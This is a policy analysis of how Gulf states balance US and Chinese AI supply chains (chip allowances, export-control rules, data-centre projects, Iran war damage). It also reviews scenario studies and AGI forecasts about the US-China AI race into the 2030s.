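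Most of Beijing's current actions fit partial divergence, although the order on state-funded data centres and the Manus decision lean towards decoupling. But Beijing has too few domestic chips, so it would allow some imports whichever outcome it preferred. Its preference will be easier to see once CXMT can make enough memory for Huawei, because if Beijing still approves foreign chips for training then, it will be doing so by choice.

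## How the Gulf states are placing themselves

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar don't make advanced chips, but they have the money and energy that AI companies need in large amounts. *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) notes that the six Gulf monarchies hold about a fifth of the world's natural gas reserves, a third of its crude oil, and four of the ten largest sovereign wealth funds. American troops help defend these countries, and China buys much of their oil. They therefore have reasons to stay on good terms with both, and their choices show how far a rich buyer can still combine the US and Chinese AI stacks.

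### Promised and working capacity

The data centres announced for the Gulf would provide far more computing power than is in use there now. The largest is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the US and UAE governments unveiled during Donald Trump's visit in May 2025. Its developer is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American chips.

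According to press reports at the time, a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Of these, 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. At two kilowatts a chip, the full allowance would fill the five-gigawatt campus in five years, while G42's share alone would take 25 years.

According to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, in November 2025. G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, only 1.4% of its campus's planned power capacity.

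The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. G42 is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

An Emirati executive promised the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE for the third quarter of 2026 (The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025)). On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed no working capacity, although its newest satellite image was a year old. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, announced that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts and was starting to test the power,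 cooling and computers before customers use them. The site is therefore a few months late but close to opening.

Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, and that the full gigawatt will provide the equivalent of two million H100s by early 2028. The full gigawatt's computing power would be more than twice Huawei's output for 2026.

Until Stargate opens, Microsoft's data centres are the best-documented AI capacity in the UAE. In November 2025 the company said it had chips there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 7,000 H100s, and licences for nearly three times that much additional capacity.

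Saudi Arabia's plans depend mostly on Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. In November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and it received a licence the same day for 6% of them. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for his company xAI. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, from October 2026, is for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The kingdom already has some working AI capacity. The American chip designer Groq opened an inference centre in Dammam in early 2025 with about 19,000 of its own chips.

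Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025 and agreed a $20 billion investment plan with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qatar has no publicly known chip allowance on the scale of the UAE's. In January 2026, both countries joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies for the AI industry.

| Project | Owner and operator | Promised | State in December 2026 |
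|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | G42 builds it; American companies will operate it | 5 gigawatts | Builders are working on the first phase only |
| Stargate UAE (first phase of the campus) | G42 probably owns the chips; OpenAI and Oracle operate the site | 1 gigawatt | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished; testing under way |
| Ajman data centre, UAE | Khazna | 100 megawatts | Finished and ready for handover |
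| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | Humain and xAI | 500 megawatts | Announced |
| Humain and Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | Humain | 84 megawatts | First stage planned for late 2026 |
| Qai and Brookfield, Qatar | Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Brookfield | $20 billion | Investment plan |

The entry for Ajman comes from MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

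Until July 2026, American exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. BIS then gave some Emirati and American organisations licence-free access. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions and into Country Group A:5, whose members get some of the easiest terms.

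Press coverage suggested that the whole country could now buy freely. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects this. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE and exempted only the following:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

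The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. It excludes state-owned companies and government contractors. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company.

BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also said the UAE had become a regional leader in enforcing export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the change will create revenue for American technology companies.

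BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX. The company had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a firm with ties to Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded testimony from the Commerce Secretary about the rule and its security risks. The investment makes the stated reasons less convincing, although it doesn't prove that MGX bought better treatment. A later administration could use it to justify reopening the deal.

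#### Conditions on the chips

G42 and Core42 have the least secure approval. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. BIS did not say what becoming an American company would require. Five days after BIS released the rule, البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. The UAE may therefore have to give up part of its leading AI company to secure the company's chip supply.

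Approved buyers must still obey the rules on forbidden uses and users. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop smuggling through the country's ports and airports. The 2025 licences also required G42 and Humain to meet security and reporting standards. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the UAE's new status will make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

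American operators are a further safeguard. When the two governments unveiled the campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region" (UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*). An American operator can see who is renting the chips and refuse a customer, which protects against unauthorised use better than a condition in a sales contract.

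Exporters still need licences to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so each large order gives the US government another chance to ask for concessions.

### The November 2026 rule and Nvidia's troubles

BIS left the Gulf states off its November list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. The control on remote access still applies everywhere, including to the UAE's approved companies. G42 can import chips without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the chips will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is roughly 300 Blackwell chips, or about 0.3% of the number that Stargate's first 200 megawatts could power.

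The rule therefore stops the Gulf from taking over the business that Malaysia and its neighbours did with Chinese labs. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE has more to lose from a downgrade than most, since it gained its new status only four months earlier.

Gulf data centres could still benefit if Nvidia sends them chips that it had planned to ship to Southeast Asia. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertain American policy and the upheaval at Nvidia could give Gulf technology companies an edge. This is plausible for companies with mostly American and local customers, but much less so for any that had hoped to rent to ByteDance or Alibaba.

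With Jensen Huang's departure, Nvidia loses a chief executive who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders. Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain should survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its contracts, but to announce fewer new deals and check more carefully how customers use its chips.

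Congress may matter more. The scandal has strengthened calls to add several chip bills to the annual defence law. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could help the Gulf states by giving them a cheap way to prove that their chips had not been moved.

### What still comes from China

G42 began withdrawing from China before the campus deal. It had worked with Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance. In January 2024, the chairman of the House select committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting the company. G42 had already said it would remove Chinese hardware, and by February it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April and took a seat on its board.

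Bloomberg later reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company under Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over G42's China-focused technology fund. Abu Dhabi therefore kept a financial interest in Chinese technology even though G42 had cut its own ties to satisfy Washington.

Chinese companies still sell cloud services in the region. Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025 and part-owns a Saudi cloud company with the state-controlled telecoms operator STC. Huawei opened a data centre in Riyadh in September 2023, as Soliman notes. These businesses can store data and run ordinary software, but they will struggle to offer large amounts of AI computing because American exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company even inside the UAE, as Mondaq explains, and Huawei has few Ascend chips to spare for foreign customers.

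Models are easier to import than chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had installed DeepSeek in its main data centre. The UAE's K2-Think began as an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, but the second version, released in January 2026, uses a base model that its developers trained themselves. The UAE could therefore replace at least one Chinese model without a long interruption, helped by its access to American chips.

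Energy equipment is the Gulf states' largest remaining link to China. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE does now. The state energy company Masdar is building a project that combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply one gigawatt day and night. The Chinese companies JA Solar and Jinko are supplying the panels, and CATL, also Chinese, is supplying the batteries. Powering the whole campus would take five such projects. In Saudi Arabia, the Chinese carmaker BYD won contracts in 2025 to supply the national electricity company with 12.5 gigawatt-hours of batteries.

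Washington has less reason to object to solar panels than to Chinese servers, because panels don't handle data. Panels and batteries also last for many years, so if China stopped selling them, new projects would slow down but existing data centres would keep their power. The Gulf is therefore less vulnerable to a Chinese cutoff of panels and batteries than to a US cutoff of chips, which need frequent replacement to stay competitive.

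### What the Iran war changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that sites in the region linked to 18 American firms, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, were legitimate targets, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of what they said was the Stargate UAE site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

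The UAE has responded by revising its plans. Four people told Reuters that the project will probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus, although the first phase should go ahead at the original site. Officials are considering:

- putting some facilities underground, and the most sensitive ones inside mountains;
- installing missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment;
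- using blast-resistant concrete and adding backup power and cooling.

G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

Spreading out the campus limits the damage from one attack. If five sites share the computing power equally, losing one leaves 80%. Inference works well across separate sites because any of them can process a user's request. Training one very large model is harder because chips at distant sites have to exchange data over slower connections. The redesigned campus may be better suited to serving users than to developing frontier models, although a one-gigawatt site could still train a large model by itself.

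Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the region, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for countries that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Investors now have to include air defences and possible outages in their costs. So far, the war has changed the design of the Abu Dhabi project without stopping it, and the first 200 megawatts are only a few months behind schedule. The war has also brought the UAE closer to Washington, as BIS's reasons for the July rule show.

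### An American outpost, a leak or a hedge

Soliman sees the Gulf as a dependable extension of the American stack. He thinks the region could install 5% to 10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, creating a third centre of computing power after the United States and China. The draft allowance of 500,000 chips a year, about 8% of Nvidia's production in 2026, falls within his range. He also argues that Washington should act quickly because China cannot yet supply gigawatt-scale data centres abroad but may be able to within a few years.

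Critics worry that the chips, or their computing power, will reach China. Moving chips out of a large campus would be hard to hide. Nvidia's newest racks hold 72 chips each, so G42's 35,000 would fill about 490 racks. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, pointed out in 2025 that an inspector could count them. Smaller buyers and traders are a greater risk, because Dubai is a major re-export centre and each of their shipments attracts less attention.

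Counting racks would not show who was using them over the internet. A Chinese lab could rent time through a company registered elsewhere, so the operator would have to identify the real customer. American operators have more reason than Emirati ones to look for hidden customers, since BIS can punish them at home. How well the safeguards work therefore depends partly on whether American companies keep running the sites as G42's role grows.

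Another objection is that the deals move American computing power offshore. Chips in Abu Dhabi are also within range of Iranian missiles. BIS says the July rule will not compromise data centre construction in the United States. That is more plausible if American sites run short of electricity, because the chips would otherwise sit idle. If the United States has enough power and chips are the scarce input, every chip sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for American data centres.

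American control would also be incomplete. Washington could cut off new chips and technical support, but the UAE would control the land and electricity. Both governments would have a reason to avoid a serious dispute, because either could make the site much less useful to the other.

Some observers instead see a deliberate policy of keeping two suppliers, and past behaviour supports this. In 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because it would not accept US conditions on Huawei's mobile network equipment. In 2024 the chief executive of Alat, a Saudi state technology company, said the company would give up Chinese investments if the United States asked, but he still described both countries as important partners.

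The evidence best supports the view that the Gulf states are hedging between the US and China, in different ways at different layers of the AI stack. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have chosen American chips for large AI clusters because no one else can supply enough. They keep Chinese suppliers for power equipment, ordinary cloud services and some models, which loses them little American goodwill. They could change this balance if Washington extended its demands or if Huawei had more to sell.

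### What the Gulf states could gain in each outcome

| Outcome | What they gain | What they must give up | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Chips from both sides at competitive prices, with fewer conditions | Their privileged access, since more countries could buy the same chips freely | Moderate; depends on cheap energy and capital |
| Partial divergence | American chips together with Chinese power equipment and open models | Large Chinese AI customers, and Chinese hardware near American chips | Moderate now; higher if Chinese chips become available |
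| Decoupling | A secure place in one stack, with good terms for joining | The other side's technology, and possibly some of its trade | High before they choose and low afterwards |

Convergence would be cheaper for the Gulf states but make them less distinctive. The UAE has spent political effort and money to get easier access to Nvidia's best chips than its neighbours have. If Washington relaxed its controls, local companies in Malaysia or Brazil could buy the same hardware just as easily. Gulf sites would then have to compete on electricity prices, construction speed and safety from attack.

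Under partial divergence, the Gulf states' weakness is that they have no alternative to Nvidia. Matching the computing power of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt with Huawei chips would take Huawei's entire output for more than two years at its 2026 rate, so the Gulf states cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers today. They can bargain more effectively with money. For example, MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the UAE has promised to pay for data centres in the United States as well as at home.

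The Gulf states' threat to switch to Chinese chips could become credible in the 2030s even if China remains far behind. If Chinese companies made a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia by 2035, or about 36 million H100-equivalents a year, an order the size of Stargate UAE would take less than 6% of one year's output. China might be willing to sell that much to win a prominent customer. But switching will be harder by then, because Gulf engineers will have spent years writing software for American chips and G42 may legally be an American company. The Gulf states will gain bargaining power only if Chinese supply grows faster than the difficulty of switching.

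Decoupling would force the Gulf states to choose between the United States and China, which they have tried to avoid. Both might offer generous terms, since each would want the region's money and its customers in Africa and South Asia. After choosing, a Gulf state would depend on one supplier and could no longer threaten to leave. It would do best to obtain long contracts and a stockpile of spare parts before committing. Even then, its data centres would fall further behind each year if new chips stopped arriving.

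Choosing the American side would probably not end trade with China in other goods, because China needs oil and the Gulf states need customers for it. It is less clear whether Washington would still allow Chinese batteries and network equipment near American data centres. If it did not, the Gulf states would have to replace suppliers for much of their power and telecoms systems as well as their AI hardware.

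### Where the UAE and Saudi Arabia differ

The UAE has tied itself more closely to the United States. It gave up more of its Chinese AI business, received licence-free access to chips and let American companies operate its largest site. The UAE has only about 11 million people, so most of Stargate's eventual capacity would have to serve users abroad. That makes the country more dependent on OpenAI and other American tenants, but also gives those companies a direct interest in maintaining the supply of chips.

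Saudi Arabia has about three times as many people as the United Arab Emirates and wants more of its computing power for its own government and industry. Humain has made agreements with several American chip designers, including AMD, Qualcomm and Groq, so it depends less on Nvidia. The US government can restrict exports by all of these companies, so the agreements protect Humain better against a shortage at one company than against an American embargo.

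Chinese companies also have a stronger position in Saudi Arabia. Besides the cloud businesses in Riyadh and DeepSeek at Aramco, Aramco's venture fund, Prosperity7, invested in the Chinese lab Zhipu in 2024, months before Washington put it on the Entity List. But Humain, the kingdom's main buyer of American chips, has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The kingdom is therefore keeping Humain separate from the country's Chinese partners, whereas the UAE made broader commitments to cut AI ties with China.

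This arrangement gives Riyadh more room to change course, but its chips arrive more slowly because exporters need a licence for each large shipment. Abu Dhabi gets chips faster and has a larger site close to opening, but it could lose more if US policy changes. Qatar has made fewer commitments to either side, and even with its $20 billion plan it would be a much smaller customer than the UAE. If BIS renews G42's approval in April 2027 without requiring American ownership, Saudi Arabia and Qatar will have a precedent for seeking the same access while keeping control of their own companies.

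## What scenario studies and forecasts say about the 2030s

A Gulf data centre that opens in 2028 could still be running in the mid-2030s, long after the present licences expire. Governments and companies use scenarios and forecasts to plan that far ahead. A scenario describes how events could unfold if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast gives a date or a probability for a defined event. Most published work on American and Chinese AI is about which country will lead, so readers often have to infer how much the two industries would depend on each other.

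### Good and bad futures for the United States

Anthropic and Rhodium Group each describe one future that favours the United States and one that favours China. Anthropic's essay covers only the years to 2028, because the company expects AI to be transforming economies by then. In its first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and disrupts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, while Chinese AI companies win customers only in a few autocracies. In its second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world.

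In the second scenario, China can export its own chips because its labs buy, smuggle or rent enough American chips to meet their needs. Looser controls would then make Chinese labs more dependent on American hardware and other countries more dependent on Chinese hardware.

Anthropic relies on published estimates and does not calculate how many months of lead a given compute advantage produces. Its range of 12 to 24 months by the end of 2028 implies that Chinese progress will slow markedly. The best Chinese model was about five months behind in July 2026. For the lag to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, Chinese labs would have to take 29 months to make the progress that American labs make in 22, which is about three quarters of the American pace. A 24-month lag would mean a third of the American pace. Chinese labs slowed to about 40% of the American pace during 2025 but recovered within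 months.

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and both restrictions it asks for would weaken those labs, so its claims about the restrictions' effects need support from people with no stake in that competition.

Rhodium Group looks further ahead, to 2035, and covers more of the stack. It scores each layer from 0 to 4, mainly by multiplying a bloc's share of world supply by four, and adjusts the scores to fit each scenario's assumptions. It groups the United States with the rest of the G7, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan and a few other partners. The table lists the allied score first and China's second.

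| Layer | 2026 | "Winning", 2035 | "Game Over", 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |

Even these deliberate extremes leave China ahead in raw materials and the allies ahead in chips and cloud.

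In "Winning", the allies keep Chinese suppliers out of their important networks. Chinese factories that make older chips lose export sales and cut back, so Chinese toolmakers lose the customers they need to develop advanced machines. This is a reply to the backfire argument, because a protected home market may be too small to support a complete chip industry if foreign markets close.

In "Game Over", Beijing uses its minerals to win relief from export controls. American companies sell more in China for a while, but Chinese suppliers displace them anyway and have EUV-class machines by 2035. One optimistic estimate is that China will have working EUV machines of its own around 2030, so the 2035 date is not extreme.

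Rhodium Group assumes in both scenarios that China will keep replacing foreign technology whatever Washington does, so they can't be used to test whether easier access to American chips would persuade China to stop. The firm sells research on China, and it wrote the scenarios to argue for an allied coalition.

### Separation and coexistence

*The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues at BCG, 2026) predicts that the US and Chinese AI stacks will become increasingly incompatible and that both governments will press other countries to choose between them. It gives no date but warns leaders that the choice may come "sooner than they think". In 2024, BCG had found that countries and companies could still mix the two.

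BCG's main data combine 19 indicators of national strength, including venture capital, patents and electricity prices, into scores for six areas. These scores do not measure compatibility, such as whether one side's software runs on the other's chips. BCG relies on examples for that, such as Apple's separate AI partner in China, and most of them come from inside the United States and China, where separation has gone furthest. BCG also sells advice to companies facing this choice, which gives it a reason to present it as urgent.

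*U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar et al., 2024) describes a calmer future but does not present it as a prediction. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that has long promoted international cooperation, produced it to find a path to peaceful coexistence. Chivvis's scenario for the mid-2030s assumes that the two economies are about the same size and that China is not stepping up efforts to take Taiwan by force.

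Chivvis thinks some technological decoupling is unavoidable but expects it to stop widening while still partial. Export controls can delay China but not cut it off completely. As Chinese research improves, each new restriction gains the United States less time, and the most sensitive technologies are already restricted. Washington would then keep its existing rules and add new ones more slowly.

Events since October 2024 don't settle whether Chivvis is right, because Washington has added controls on remote access but relaxed those on the H200. The value of a delay also depends on how fast AI improves, which is a more serious problem for Chivvis's argument. If progress speeds up, a one-year delay could matter more in 2028 than it did in 2024, and Washington would have a reason to keep adding controls.

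Yan (2026), in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, expects intense competition until 2035 with a low risk of direct war. Yan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the competition will move towards cyberspace and AI, where the two countries may also develop common rules. Those rules could exist under either partial divergence or decoupling.

### How the power of AI changes the picture

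Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, which Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints. They ask three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence, meaning that it far surpasses humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long time?
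- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or waiting to imitate what others invent?

Each of the three questions has two possible answers, so there are eight possible worlds. The table shows what Sullivan and Feldman think export controls would do in the four worlds where China is racing.

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Worth tightening at every layer of the chip supply chain | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time |
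| **Limited AI** | Slow China's advance, but could also hinder American sales abroad | Help little, and could harm American sales |

Sullivan served in the administration that introduced the main chip controls, so he has a stake in their reputation. But the essay identifies conditions under which the controls would fail.

The current situation fits both the scenarios in which catching up is easy and those in which it is hard. Chinese labs have matched new American models within months, but China is years behind in chipmaking machines and the memory that chips require. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that software may be much easier to copy than hardware. If so, the difficulty of catching up depends on how much hardware the next advance needs.

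*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, examines whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide range of tasks. It concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. Individual labs differ, though, and Zhipu's founder told employees in July that the company was still pursuing AGI, according to Rhodium Group.

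The think tank also argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to find uses where AGI was worth its cost. It advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first, which means either country could end up copying the other.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published eight scenarios for AGI in July 2025. Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, use them to illustrate possible effects on world order. A summary carried by Geopolitic.ro (2025) covers three:

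- in "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI, which strengthens American rivals and especially China;
- in "The New '90s", a few centralised projects build it, and the United States pulls ahead;
- in "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development after a large AI malfunction.

Chip controls matter most if AGI requires enormous clusters, because then only a few organisations can build it and governments can find them. If a modest cluster is enough, a country short of advanced chips could still build it.

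### The scenarios by outcome

None of these authors uses exactly the categories of convergence, partial divergence and decoupling, so the table gives the closest match.

| Closest outcome | Study | Date | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | None | | |
| Partial divergence | Anthropic, second scenario | 2028 | Washington leaves gaps in its controls |
| Partial divergence | Rhodium Group, "Game Over" | 2035 | Allies fail to coordinate, and Beijing uses its minerals as leverage |
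| Partial divergence | Chivvis and colleagues | Mid-2030s | New controls bring smaller and smaller benefits |
| Decoupling | Anthropic, first scenario | 2028 | Washington tightens controls and limits distillation |
| Decoupling | Rhodium Group, "Winning" | 2035 | Allies shut out Chinese suppliers and build replacements |
| Decoupling | Lang and colleagues | No date | Both governments seek self-reliance |
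| Varies | Sullivan and Feldman, eight worlds | No date | Power of AI, ease of copying and China's choice to race |
| Varies | Pavel and colleagues, eight futures | Arrival of AGI | How centralised its development is |

Anthropic's second scenario is the closest to convergence, because in it Chinese labs train on American chips and almost match American models. But the two sides still sell rival hardware and models abroad.

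The number of rows that share an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Rhodium Group and Anthropic chose opposite futures to make a contrast, and the real one could lie between them. Both also present the future mainly as a choice for Western governments, which suits a policy argument but gives less weight to things those governments don't control, such as how quickly CXMT improves its yields.

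Detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the whole scenario has only about a 26% chance.

Sullivan and Feldman encourage officials to assign probabilities to their worlds, but this is difficult because the three answers affect each other. If superintelligence, hard catching-up and a Chinese decision to race each had an independent 50% chance, each of the eight worlds would have a 12.5% chance. If China instead raced 80% of the time when superintelligence was possible, the chance of the most dangerous world, in which superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China races, would rise to 20%, while the chance of the same world with China holding back would fall to 5%.

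Scenarios are more useful for identifying what to watch. Rhodium Group will track whether China replaces foreign technology faster than the allies replace Chinese minerals. It will also watch Taiwan, to which most of the other scenarios give little attention. A blockade that stopped TSMC's exports would reduce America's lead in compute much faster than Huawei could.

"Plateau", a scenario by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes models in 2026 that still make mistakes in basic reasoning because developers are running out of data. Instead, progress sped up that year. AI could still level off later, but not in the way the scenario describes.

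### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has published some of the shortest AI timelines. Its forecasts focus on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

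Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They conclude that AI alone is speeding up progress 1.7 times, which matches 2^0.8. At the ends of METR's range, the same formula gives 1.2 and 2.4 times, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number.

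Other researchers gave their forecasts to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debates Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training tasks for AI. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the AI safety researcher of that name, who recently joined OpenAI's board.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
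|---|---|---|---|
| Six authors (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| The same six | 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% |
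| Erdil | 27 November | The same event | About 20% |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration that begins when AI improves AI. The first three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They are also not independent, because Kokotajlo is one of the six authors.

Forecasts like these can change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they were somewhat more confident. But even the fastest version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred in November, and they have not worked out why the model was wrong. The group also campaigns for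 a pause in frontier development, and a short timeline makes that case more urgent.

Surveys reach more people, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. But they didn't give a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116, although the two events are very similar. The survey also predates the progress made since 2024.

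### When a lead in compute compounds

According to Anthropic, a lead in compute produces a lead in ideas, because a lab with more chips runs more experiments and finds better training methods, which let it get more out of each chip. Once AI does much of the research, more chips also mean more AI researchers, and the lead could grow by itself.

Lang and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States already has eight times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites a study that projects a future ratio of about 11 if Washington tightens its export controls. The two figures come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of tighter controls.

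An eightfold lead in compute has produced a lead of only about five months in models, partly because Chinese labs can learn from American ones. A simple model shows how these two forces interact. Let one unit of progress be what American labs used to achieve in a month. American labs advance by *a* units a month, and Chinese labs would advance by *c* on their own. Copying also closes a share *k* of the gap each month. The gap *G* stops changing when the amount it grows, *a* − *c*, equals the amount that copying removes, *k* × *G*. So

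*G* = (*a* − *c*) / *k*.

The values below are invented, with those in the starting case chosen to reproduce the present gap. The last column is the time since American labs were at China's level, calculated by dividing the gap by the American pace.

| Case | *a* | *c* | *k* | Gap in units of progress | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| AI speeds up research in both countries | 1.7 | 0.85 | 10% | 8.5 | 5 |
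| AI speeds up American research only | 1.7 | 0.5 | 10% | 12 | 7 |
| The same, but Washington halves copying | 1.7 | 0.5 | 5% | 24 | 14 |
| The same, but copying is three times faster | 1.7 | 0.5 | 30% | 4 | 2 |

If AI speeds up research equally in both countries, the lag stays at five months but represents 70% more progress. Of these cases, only the one that combines faster American research with less copying reaches Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. A one-time speed-up widens the gap, but the gap eventually stops growing. The lead keeps compounding only if American research keeps accelerating faster than Chinese research and copying can match.

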